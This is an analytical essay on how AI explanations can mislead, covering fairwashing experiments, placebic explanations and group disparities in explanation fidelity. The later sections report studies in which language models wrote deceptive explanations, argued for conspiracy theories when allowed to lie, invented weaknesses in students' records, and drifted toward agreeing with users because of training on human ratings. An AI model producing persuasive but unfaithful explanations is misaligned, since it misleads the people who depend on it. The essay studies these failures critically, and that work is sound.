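Researchers who develop explanation methods often test them by asking people how much they trust, like or understand the explanations. An explanation that persuades people to accept bad advice can do well on such a test. Herman (2017) argued in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that relying on these tests would gradually change the methods, perhaps without their developers noticing.

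### Herman's argument

Herman treats an explanation as a simpler model that approximates a complicated one. A descriptive explanation matches the complicated model as closely as its format allows. One such format is a decision tree, a chart of questions that leads to a decision. A persuasive explanation gives up some of this fidelity to suit its user, for example by being shorter or closer to what the user already believes. Herman associates descriptive explanations with the goal of transparency, and persuasive ones with the goals of trust and understanding, which depend on the user's mind as well as the model.

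People tend to trust and understand a model better when it matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, ranking explanations by how much users trust them will eventually put one that repeats the user's mistake above one that matches the model. For instance, applicants who are convinced that lenders ignore postcodes might prefer letters that never mention postcodes, even if the model used them.

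Publication then strengthens the effect, because journals and conferences publish the methods with the best scores and researchers model new methods on the published ones. If a method scored well partly because one of its features suited a human preference, later methods inherit that feature, even if nobody knows it raised the score. Herman calls this "implicit human cognitive bias". Machine translation researchers also rely on human ratings, but they can tolerate human preferences more easily because they are trying to match human performance.

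Herman offered no data. The prediction holds only if people's ratings of explanations depend on something other than fidelity, researchers choose methods by those ratings, and nobody checks fidelity separately.

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, come close to the situation Herman feared. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake online reviews, then had a language model explain a fake-review detector's decisions using the cues these people had mentioned, such as personal detail and a coherent story. In a test with 166 people, these explanations scored higher than a display highlighting the words that most influenced the detector on all six measures, including satisfaction and trust.

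But Naveed and colleagues measured only people's opinions of the explanations, and they acknowledge that the explanations aren't guaranteed to match how the model works. Even if the detector had relied on word frequencies, people might still have preferred an explanation about missing personal detail. Naveed and colleagues recommend that future tests check both whether an explanation fits the model and whether it helps people judge the evidence.

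### Two remedies

Herman's first remedy is to produce a fully descriptive explanation before adapting it to any user. A program might fit a decision tree of depth 40, in which a single decision can take 40 questions, and then prune everything below depth 10. Researchers can check the first step by computer, without expensive tests on people. They can also measure how much fidelity is lost in the pruning.

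The second remedy is to write the user's traits into the formula that the program minimises. Herman's example is "user conviction", a number C from 0 to 1 for how far users trust their own judgment over the explanation. Added to an ordinary measure of fidelity, it gives:

error = (explanation's prediction − model's output)² + C × (explanation's prediction − user's expectation)²

The program adds this up over many cases, but a single case shows the effect. The scorecard gives an applicant 485 points, while the applicant, who assumes that postcodes don't count, expects 505. If C is 0, the best explanation implies a score of 485. If C is 0.25, it implies 489, and if C is 1, it implies 495, as though the postcode penalty were 10 points instead of 20. Raising C makes the explanation less accurate, but anyone who reads the formula can see the compromise and set C back to 0.

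Herman admits three drawbacks to this remedy. Any trait the designers leave out will still bias the results unnoticed. Finding out what users know is expensive, and the answer is never complete. A formula with several goals is also harder to minimise.

The first remedy has a weakness that Herman does not list. If researchers choose how to shorten the tree by asking which version people trust most, the drift will happen in the second step instead, but they would still have the full tree to compare with the shortened one.

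### Whether simplifying is a form of persuasion

Cutting the tree from depth 40 to depth 10 is persuasion by Herman's definition. But a tree with two branches at each question can already have 1,024 endpoints at depth 10, and more than a trillion at depth 40. A real tree of depth 40 would have far fewer, but still too many for a person to take in, so the most faithful version would inform nobody.

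Whether an explanation is descriptive or persuasive also depends on how someone describes its format. Herman allows a format to include a size limit, such as trees less than 10 questions deep. The most faithful tree within that limit is descriptive, but the same tree would be persuasive if someone had made it by cutting down a larger tree.

The lender's letter has the same ambiguity. If the format is a list of two reasons, the letter is arguably descriptive, because missed payments and debt account for more of the lost points than any other pair. The letter omits the postcode because someone decided that two reasons were enough, and Herman's definition takes that decision as given.

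It seems more useful to ask whether a change helps people understand the model or only makes them more likely to approve of it. Fleisher defends stand-in models by comparing them with idealised scientific models. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that such distortions can be legitimate but finds that leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods fall short as idealisations. Calling a distortion a simplification is therefore not enough to justify it.

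This distinction also narrows Herman's disagreement with Miller, who advised designers to build on human biases. Miller is mainly concerned with whether people can use an explanation, and Herman with whether anyone can still find out what the model did. A lender could satisfy both by keeping the full scorecard available and basing a short letter to the applicant on it. They still disagree when Miller allows that a less likely explanation may be preferable if it is more convincing, because Herman wants designers to control that trade-off.

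*Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on what people want from explanations also shows how to deceive them. In its experiment, 50 people chose routes on maps marked with travel times. An AI then recommended a route, typically a longer one, and people could change their choice. Four versions of the AI gave explanations designed around findings from Miller's survey, and 44 of the 50 people changed their route at least once.

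A long, technical-sounding text and a comparison with only the slower alternatives each changed people's choices more than 43% of the time. Flattery changed them 18% of the time and statistics 15%. A fifth version, which gave no explanation and listed the routes by speed in a table, still changed 10.7% of choices.

Nobody had to drive the slower route, so giving way had no downside. The long text's success is also weak evidence that Miller's advice is to blame, since Miller found that people prefer a few selected causes. The selective comparison is better evidence, because a well-chosen contrast case normally makes an explanation more relevant.

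### High fidelity and misplaced trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether people would trust a discriminatory model if its explanation looked respectable. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts a program should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students most often ruled out race and gender and wanted it to use past jail terms and missed court dates.

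Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the facts the students wanted. They showed 41 of the students either the model or one of three stand-ins for it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| A stand-in using race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
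| A stand-in using none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| A stand-in using jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The students' trust in the model depended on which facts the explanation included, even though the explanations were about equally faithful to the model. Each group had only about ten students, but the differences in trust were very large. Of six other students who could explore the model interactively, including how it treated different races and genders, only one trusted it.

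Fidelity here means how often the stand-in and the model make the same prediction. A stand-in can leave out race and still score 98% because other facts about a person, such as their postcode, often carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that fidelity can be perfect even when the explanation names the wrong input. In their proof, the model uses a forbidden input and the explanation uses a permitted input that always has the same value as the forbidden one, so every prediction matches.

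The proof is a problem for Herman's first remedy, because Herman also suggests measuring fidelity by comparing predictions. Choosing the stand-in with the highest fidelity would have selected the one of the three that revealed race and gender, but by only 0.7 percentage points. With perfectly matched inputs, there would be no difference in fidelity. Finding out which input the model uses requires changing one input while holding the other fixed.

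Making a discriminatory model look fair is called fairwashing. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, points out that it doesn't require a false statement. For example, a bank that unjustifiably favours one demographic group might be able to truthfully tell a rejected applicant that twice the income would have led to approval.

The bank would often have many explanations to choose from. Goethals and colleagues ran several counterfactual programs on one rejected applicant in a set of Australian credit records. One program changed a single input, whether the applicant had a bank account. Another produced an approved profile that differed in all 14 inputs, including sex.

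### Explanations with little or no content

A placebo explanation has the form of a reason but adds no information. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library's copying machine to let someone go ahead of them. When the person asking had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when told the person was in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies".

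Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebic explanations with a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw placebos, such as the claim that the app needed the mother's details because the algorithm required them. The other ten read how the app supposedly used her details to calculate calories and nutrients.

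| | No explanation | Placebo | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

These groups are too small for precise conclusions, and all the participants had a background in computing. The app was also a mock-up that calculated nothing, so even the full explanations described a process that did not exist. Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers compare new explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation. This would separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of being given any reason at all, and partly answer Herman's worry about human ratings.

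Accurate information can also work like a placebo if it is irrelevant to the question. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Its accuracy of 93.7% sounds impressive but is lower than the 94.8% it would have achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

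The researchers divided 83 people into three groups and asked them to judge whether eight candidates would pass. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had built the model. The second also saw accuracy figures. The third saw all this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender.

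People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They also trusted it more, with a trust score of 25.3 points compared with 16.8 in the group with the least information. In that group, 12 of 28 people mentioned possible problems with race or gender, a higher share than in the groups that saw more. Nobody worked out exactly how the model made its predictions.

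The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker. The group given the least information rated racial fairness at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while the other two groups both rated it at 4.8. Ratings of gender fairness, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between groups.

However, people do not accept every plausible explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants tended to stick to their own intuitions, and fewer followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. This may be because many people have opinions about pop songs, whereas few can judge a nutrition plan or a stranger's chance of passing an exam.

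An explanation can also make people trust a system too little. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A developer whose model works in an unfamiliar way could therefore lose users' trust by explaining it faithfully, and so has a reason to prefer a more familiar but less faithful explanation.

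### False explanations written by language models

Language models can argue fluently for almost any claim. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then called each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and people could revise their rating. About half the participants also read a reason written by GPT-3 for each verdict.

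Wrong verdicts without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Explanations whose conclusions did not follow from their premises were less effective at convincing people of false headlines.

Danry and colleagues also report that false explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did. That comparison is less secure, partly because they had not planned it in advance and partly because the rating scale can limit the effect of honest explanations. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4, for example, can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a false one. The explanations were arguments about the news, not accounts of how the AI had reached its verdict.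 The study therefore shows how persuasive a false reason can be, but it does not measure the effect of an unfaithful explanation of a model's decision.

Newer models have a similar power. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) describes experiments in which several models, told that they could lie, argued for or against a conspiracy theory. They could substantially shift average belief in both directions. People rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative, so a developer who judged the models only by those ratings would have preferred the ones that misled. Later corrections reversed the damage. Instructing a model to give only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

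### Misleading without meaning to

In most of these experiments, researchers set out to mislead people, but outside the laboratory explanations can mislead without anyone intending it. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, attributes deceptive explanations to technical limits, human biases and organisations' priorities as well as to malice. Danry and colleagues mention that training language models partly on human ratings of their answers can encourage them to agree with users instead of telling them the truth, which closely resembles Herman's drift.

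Three lenders could therefore send the applicant with 485 points the same letter, about missed payments and debt. The first wants to hide its postcode penalty. A programmer at the second set the software to print the two largest penalties and thought no more about it. The third tried several kinds of letter on real applicants and kept the one they rated most satisfactory, without noticing that letters mentioning the postcode had made people angry and scored badly.

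Only the first lender is guilty of deception. Intention matters for deciding whom to blame or punish, but it makes no difference to the applicant. An investigator who searched for dishonest instructions might catch the first lender but would find nothing at the other two. Comparing the letters with the scorecards would show that all three lenders left out the postcode.

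## How to tell a misleading bias from a harmless one

Since three lenders can send the same letter for three different reasons, their motives do not show whether the letter does any damage. Waters and Honenberger offer a better starting point. They give three grounds on which a bias can be unacceptable: it makes something a less accurate representation of what it is meant to represent, it treats people unfairly, or it departs from a valid ideal of how to process information, such as the rules of probability. For explanations, these grounds suggest three questions:

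1. Does the explanation leave its recipient with false beliefs about something they needed to know?
2. Does it serve some people worse than others?
3. Could the explainer defend the rule for choosing what to mention to the person who receives the explanation?

A bad answer to one of these is a reason to object, but not a conclusive one. Waters and Honenberger stress that some inaccuracy is inevitable and that other benefits can outweigh it. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they add that even an unfair inequality may be acceptable if the worst-off still benefit and no fairer system is feasible.

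An explanation can also fail on several grounds at once. Waters and Honenberger imagine a food charity that has promised to rank requests by need and then by distance, but puts requests from certain places at the bottom. This breaks the charity's own rule and treats people unfairly. Distinguishing the grounds still matters because they call for different remedies. Rewording a lender's letters may be enough if they create false beliefs, but it will not help if a stand-in model is less faithful for one group.

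### What the recipient needed to know

Every explanation leaves people ignorant of something, so we can only judge whether it creates false beliefs in relation to a purpose. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) imagines a bank that refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. An applicant who wants to do better next time can use that information. Someone who wants to judge whether the refusal was fair also needs to know why the bank considers loan history. It may be a sign of responsible borrowing, or the bank may use it only because it tends to go with wealth.

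Likewise, the letter about missed payments and debt helps the applicant with 485 points if they want to know what to change, but not if they are deciding whether to contest the refusal. Everything in the letter is true, but someone who reads two ordinary reasons will probably conclude, wrongly, that there was nothing else to object to.

A letter can be unhelpful without being misleading. If the lender said it had listed only two of several reasons, the applicant would still not learn about the postcode penalty, but would know that the list was incomplete.

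Broad purposes such as "knowing what to change" may still be too vague. An applicant who is about to move across town has an unusually easy way to gain 20 points, which the letter leaves out. Checking for fairness also covers more than one task. Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed four styles of explanation to more than 160 online workers. They found that some styles may be better at exposing problems that run through a whole model, and others at exposing unequal treatment in particular cases.

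### Explanations that are worse for some groups

An explanation method can be accurate on average but inaccurate for one group of people. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with an imaginary diagnostic program that wrongly relies, for all patients, on facts such as the name of the hospital. The explanations for male patients reveal this, so doctors ignore the program and use their own judgment. The explanations for female patients wrongly cite fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the program and misdiagnose more women.

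To find out how common such differences are, Dai and colleagues compared six explanation methods on records of loans, students and criminal defendants. They found statistically significant differences between groups in 30 of 162 comparisons, whereas chance alone would produce about eight at most. In one test of fidelity, they slightly altered the inputs outside an explanation's top five and measured how much the model's output changed. The groups differed significantly on this test in 11 of 36 comparisons. Each comparison used only five random splits of the data, so these counts are rough.

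Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured the gaps between groups. The methods they tested included LIME, which fits a simple stand-in model around one case at a time. They checked how often the stand-in made the same prediction as the original model. They also used a ranking measure, which ignores the cut-off between the two predictions and checks whether the stand-in gives higher scores to the people for whom the original predicts the outcome. The table shows the average gap in percentage points.

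| Prediction | Groups compared | Neural network, same prediction | Neural network, ranking | Simpler linear model, same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Sex | 20.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 12.2 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Race | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The gap for income is large by one measure and modest by the other, which suggests that the stand-in ranked people fairly well but often put the cutoff in the wrong place. The cutoff matters to someone who wants to understand a refusal. In the bar exam data, the stand-in agreed with the neural network 21.4 percentage points less often for the worst-served racial group than for everyone on average. Overall fidelity was above 85% in every setting, so a developer who checked only the average could easily have missed this. The worst-served group was not always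 the smallest.

SHAP had no gaps when it used every input, because its figures then add up to the model's output for each person. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues used fewer inputs, and LIME's gaps also grew as they removed inputs. Shortening an explanation can therefore make it less equal. The gaps for neural networks narrowed in three of the four data sets, but did not close, when LIME's stand-ins were retrained to concentrate on cases they had got wrong.

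Some gaps in explanation quality between groups originate in the data or the model. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which these gaps widened when the training records covered only part of a group's normal range, when an input had a different relation to the outcome in one group, or when the model lacked a relevant input. The effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models. In lending, for example, a late payment might mean something different for seasonal workers than for other borrowers. A lender with this problem might need better records more than a better explanation method.

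### Equal quality and identical content

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) propose that explanations for people who are alike in all relevant respects should not depend on their race, sex or other protected group. In their example, a model approves two loan applicants who differ only in protected group, but the explanations show that it penalised one more for debt and rewarded the other more for income.

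This is a good reason to object to the model. If the explanations are faithful, though, they reveal the difference, and forcing them to match would hide it. Dai and colleagues make a similar point about length. If a model really uses more inputs for one group, its explanations for that group should probably be longer, and trimming them to equal length could make them less faithful. People can reasonably demand explanations of equal quality for each group, which sometimes requires different content.

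Explanations that are equally faithful to the model may not be equally useful to the people who receive them. Two loan applicants could receive equally accurate letters when only one of them reads the lender's language well. Popoola and Sheppard use the term "epistemic fairness" for an equal ability to understand explanations and act on them, and report that no existing metric measures it.

Differences in wording are easy to find but hard to interpret. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) had five language models explain identical decisions about people whose names or other details suggested different groups. The explanations differed significantly in length, tone and five other respects, as well as in a rough proxy for faithfulness. But the main test checked only whether the typical size of the differences, regardless of direction, was above zero. Almost any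 two non-identical texts would pass, so the result does not show that the models served one group worse.

### Research with mostly Western participants

People may also differ in the kind of explanation they expect. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) cites psychological studies in which people in the United States tended to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs, attitudes or character, while people in countries such as India, Korea and China more often cited social norms or circumstances. *Understanding AI outputs* (Carman and Peters, 2024), a summary for general readers, applies this distinction to a program that diagnoses flu. The diagnosis can be explained by saying that the program "thinks" the patient has flu, given their symptoms, or that the symptoms match the diagnostic criteria on which developers trained it.

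Peters and Carman reviewed 206 studies, published from 2012 to 2022, that tested AI explanations on people. In 93.7% of them, the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect their results, and in 48.1% they did not report where the participants came from. Of the 107 studies that did, 81.3% had only Western participants, meaning people from rich, industrialised democracies. In 70.1% of the 107, the researchers drew conclusions about users or people in general. These studies did not have noticeably more diverse participants than the rest.

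According to Peters and Carman, Miller's influential survey also overgeneralises when it claims that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They cite research in which participants from East Asia preferred more detailed explanations than Western participants did. A letter with two reasons might therefore seem suitably brief to one applicant and evasive to another.

This is strong evidence of a bias in how researchers choose participants and state conclusions, but much weaker evidence that existing explanations serve anyone badly. None of the 206 studies compared people's reactions to the two kinds of explanation in the flu example, and Peters and Carman accept that the effect is untested. Country is also a crude substitute for culture, and someone can dislike the wording of an explanation without being misled by it. Still, a lender with customers from many backgrounds can't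 assume that a letter tested on American volunteers will work equally well for all of them.

### A rule the lender could defend to the applicant

Asking a lender to defend its selection rule assumes that it owes the applicant some account of its choices. Taylor makes a moral case for this, apart from any legal duty. Explanations let people check whether a decision was fair. They also protect people's autonomy by showing them what they could do to get a different result, or that nothing they do will help. Finally, they let the public judge whether a system is causing wider social harm.

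Taylor argues that the value of explanations establishes a right to them only if it justifies the burden on whoever must provide them, and raises three difficulties. For complex models, nobody may be able to reliably identify which factors made the difference. Judging fairness sometimes requires knowing the reasons behind a decision, and a program may not have reasons in the sense that a person does. A general right would also require far more openness from institutions than anyone ever demanded of bank managers. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated systems mainly by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favour the rich.

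These difficulties barely apply to a scorecard. Anyone at the lender can see which penalties made the difference, and the people who introduced the postcode penalty presumably had reasons for it. The rule for choosing what to tell applicants can still be clear when the model is opaque. Somebody decided to report the two largest factors, and an applicant can reasonably ask why.

Judging by outcomes is a useful addition, because comparing refusal rates across neighbourhoods could show the effect of the postcode penalty without any letters. But a refused applicant would not learn from this comparison what to change, and Taylor leaves open how well a focus on outcomes can protect fairness and autonomy.

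The lender that deliberately hides its postcode penalty could not defend its rule to the applicant, because the rule works only if the applicant doesn't know about it. The lender that kept the best-rated letter would have to tell the applicant that the letter leaves out whatever makes people angry. The lender whose programmer chose the two largest penalties has a better defence, since short letters are easier to use, but that defence is weaker once the applicant learns that removing the omitted penalty alone would have led to approval.

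Defending a rule is different from pleasing the recipient, because the defence has to satisfy someone who knows what the rule leaves out.

The rule for choosing an explanation is worth examining even when it has misled no one. A lender that sends whichever letter applicants like best may do no harm while it operates in a town with no penalised postcodes. The same procedure would start to mislead people as soon as the lender opened a branch in a town that had them.

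### Five cases

**Simplification.** Suppose a lender's letter lists all three penalties but omits the points the applicant gained for income and years at their address. The letter still contains what the applicant needs to improve their score or object to the postcode penalty. The lender omits the gains from everyone's letter, and can defend this by stating that it lists everything that counted against the applicant. This simplification is harmless for most purposes, but it could mislead someone checking for clerical errors. If the lender had recorded too low an income, and the correct figure would have earned 15 more points, the applicant should have been approved with 500 points. Because the letter doesn't mention income, they would have no reason to check that figure.

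**An unusual cause.** A loan officer tells the same applicant only that their postcode counted against them, because this is true of few applicants. This is useful to an experienced borrower who already knows that lenders consider missed payments and debt. A first-time borrower might conclude that their payment record was fine and do nothing about it. The officer can defend mentioning only the unusual cause in a conversation with someone whose knowledge they can gauge, but not as a rule for letters to strangers. Some unusual causes are not useful for any purpose. Learning that the smoker was not wearing a green cap, for example, does not help anyone prevent another festival fire.

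Van den Bulck and colleagues had language models explain why a school had hypothetically assigned students to remedial classes. For a third of these students, all three of the most important factors made passing more likely. Two of the models then presented good signs as risks, for example by writing "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" to students who had never failed a class. A student could come to believe something false about their own record. Students in poorer health were more often in this situation (44%, compared with 25% of the others), so the inventions affected them more. No school could defend a rule of inventing a weakness whenever it lacked a better reason. The models could have given an honest explanation, because the researchers had told them the student's predicted risk of failing and the cut-off of 10%. A student with mostly good signs could still be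 above that cut-off.

In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained hypothetical law school rejections. When given the applicants' race, it often added a true and reassuring detail, such as "your gender and race played no role in this decision". It did so for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the 38% figure fell to 10%.

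The sentence is true in that the prediction model had not used race or gender, but Balagopalan and colleagues found that other inputs in the same law school records could help identify an applicant's race. The sentence could therefore give too much reassurance to someone deciding whether to complain. It also used up part of a 250-word limit. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the factors outside the top three, compared with 28.0% when the language model did not know their race. It would be hard for a school to defend giving some applicants less information in order to assure them of equal treatment, though it might defend including the sentence for everyone.

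An explanation can be faithful for most people but not for a particular group. The stand-in model that left out the postcode penalty matched the invented scorecard for 98% of all applicants, but for only 80% of those in the penalised postcodes. If no better explanation were possible, the lender might justify using the stand-in with a warning to applicants in those postcodes. But the lender has the scorecard and could print it, so that justification doesn't apply.

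### Judging harm in advance

One objection to the test is that nobody can tell whether an explanation misleads people until they have used it. The same letter might send one applicant to a debt adviser and another to a lawyer. Predictions of the harm also rest on guesswork. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who used a model and its explanations to choose law students. When the fidelity of the explanations differed more between men and women, the accuracy of the officer's decisions did too. They estimated that unequal explanations could lead to the wrong decision for more than 200 of 60,000 applicants a year. But they took their figures for how explanations influence people from experiments on a different task, and they call for studies with real users.

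The objection holds for predicting the final harm, but much of the test doesn't require that prediction. A developer can measure fidelity separately for each group before anyone reads an explanation, and the lender can examine its selection rule on paper. The lender could also check for false beliefs by showing draft letters to volunteers, asking whether anything else might have counted against the applicant, and comparing their answers with the scorecards.

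Waiting for harm to appear is also a poor alternative to checking in advance, because people who have been misled often don't know it. An applicant who has never heard of the postcode penalty won't complain about it, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the letters are harmless. But some effects appear only later, as in the hiring experiment where people's choices shifted after the biased assistant had stopped advising them. Checking in advance reduces the need for later checks but doesn't replace them.

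### Recipients with several purposes

It is also hard to judge an explanation by its purpose when recipients have more than one. The applicant with 485 points may want both to pay down debt and to complain. Some purposes may only emerge after reading the letter, since an applicant who had never thought of contesting a refusal might do so after learning about the postcode. If the lender judged its letter only by the purposes applicants mentioned beforehand, it could justify hiding the postcode penalty on the grounds that nobody had asked about it.

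The test therefore has to cover purposes the explainer can foresee, even if a particular recipient hasn't expressed them. A lender knows that some refused applicants will want to reapply, some will suspect an error and some will want to object. But Taylor holds that a single explanation doesn't have to serve every purpose, as long as people have access to other explanations that serve the rest. A short letter about debt can be acceptable if the applicant can also find out about the postcode and has some reason to look.

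Serving one purpose can still leave less space and attention for another. A longer letter might help the few applicants who want to object but make it harder for the rest to see what to change. The test does not determine how to weigh these interests, but the possible losses are often unequal. A line about the postcode penalty takes a few seconds to read, even for applicants who don't need it, but leaving it out may prevent an applicant from challenging the penalty.

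## Designing explanations with human biases in mind

Researchers have tried designing explanations around the biases of the people who read them. In *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) matched particular biases to particular kinds of explanation. For example, a doctor inclined to confirm a first diagnosis might benefit from seeing how common the disease is. They developed five such strategies with 14 clinicians for an intensive-care diagnosis tool. This was a design exercise, and they did not measure whether the clinicians became less biased. Later researchers have run experiments to test whether explanations can reduce bias, with mixed results.

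### Selecting causes as people do

In the 2017 survey, Miller advised designers to give explanations that mention a few causes and contrast the decision with an alternative. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn et al., 2025) tested whether people prefer such explanations. Each of 698 US adults read one of six stories in which an AI made a decision, such as refusing a loan, and ranked six explanations of the decision. One explanation listed all the causes, and another was a counterfactual. The others compared the person with their own past, with someone who got the opposite result, or with people who got the same result.

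Across the six stories, people ranked the complete explanation highest for usefulness, trust and every other quality they judged. They found its important information harder to pick out, but felt it helped them most to understand the decision. The exception was the loan story, where people preferred the counterfactual and the comparison with a successful applicant, perhaps because someone who has just been refused wants to know what to change.

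These rankings are evidence against a general rule that explanations should be selective. But the complete explanations covered only a few factors, and a complete account of a learned model would be far longer. The researchers also measured people's preferences, not their understanding. About a fifth of participants commented on particular factors, and many of them favoured explanations that cited a factor they already considered important. Five people who read the loan story considered demographic details, such as age, irrelevant or unnecessary. Designing letters around such preferences risks the loss of fidelity that Herman predicted.

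### Correcting for what the reader will infer

People combine an explanation with what they already believe, so a true explanation can leave them with a false conclusion. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that explanations cannot improve people's understanding of a model's errors without some assumption about the knowledge and intuitions people bring to the task. Designers therefore have to consider what people already know and believe. An explanation computed from a model contains information only about the model. It can help someone predict the model's decisions, but recognising a wrong decision also requires some knowledge of the world. A loan officer who reads that late winter payments counted against a seasonal worker can spot the problem only if they know that such workers often catch up in summer.

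Bayesian teaching builds such an assumption into the choice of explanation. A program estimates what a reader would conclude from each available explanation, then favours those that lead to the intended conclusion. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives a formula for this, which in words is:

chance of choosing an explanation = (how probable the intended conclusion would seem to the reader after this explanation × the explanation's prior chance of selection) ÷ (the sum of the same product for every available explanation)

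Suppose a lender wants the applicant with 485 points to realise that postcodes count, and can show them one anonymous past case. A typical reader might think it 10% likely that postcodes count after seeing an approved applicant with no missed payments, 25% after seeing a refused neighbour, and 90% after seeing someone like the colleague across town, who differs only in postcode. If the three cases have equal prior chances, the program picks the colleague's case 72% of the time (0.90 ÷ (0.10 + 0.25 + 0.90)).

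*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) reports tests of this method. People tend to assume that an AI will judge things as they would, which is called belief projection and makes the AI's mistakes especially hard for them to predict. When the program selected examples from the AI's training data, people predicted the AI's classifications better. The program could also predict which examples would make people's predictions worse. This ability is good evidence that the program models readers reasonably well, but it also makes the method easy to misuse. Because the formula works for any intended conclusion, a lender could use it to find the case most likely to convince applicants that postcodes do not matter.

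A simpler approach is to predict the mistake people are likely to make and address it in the explanation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had people choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. An ordinary explanation listed the ways the AI's choice, such as pilates, suited the character. A contrastive explanation compared that choice with a likely wrong answer, such as resistance training, which a model had predicted from other people's answers. One group instead saw a comparison with a random exercise, and another chose an exercise before reading why the AI's choice was better. Afterwards, all 628 participants in the analysis answered five questions without help.

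| Help during practice | Correct without help afterwards | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Comparison with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Comparison with their own earlier answer | 43% | 59% |
| Comparison with a predicted mistake | 47% | 58% |

People who read explanations that addressed their likely mistake learned significantly more than those who read ordinary ones. It is less clear that predicting the mistake helped, because the advantage over a random comparison could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The test came immediately after practice, so nobody knows whether the learning lasted. People who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking also gained more.

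The contrastive explanations did not make people better at rejecting wrong advice, perhaps partly because of the design. When the AI was wrong, the explanation compared its choice with an even worse one, so a participant who picked the better of the two still got the answer wrong.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so that they think about a decision instead of accepting advice automatically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and pause to consider another diagnosis. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) lists four versions for AI advice. The system can show its recommendation only on request, ask people to decide first and then let them revise, make them wait 30 seconds, or give them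 an explanation without the recommendation.

In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. Kornowicz reports in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) that forcing also failed to improve overall performance in that experiment, presumably because people rejected some good advice along with the bad.

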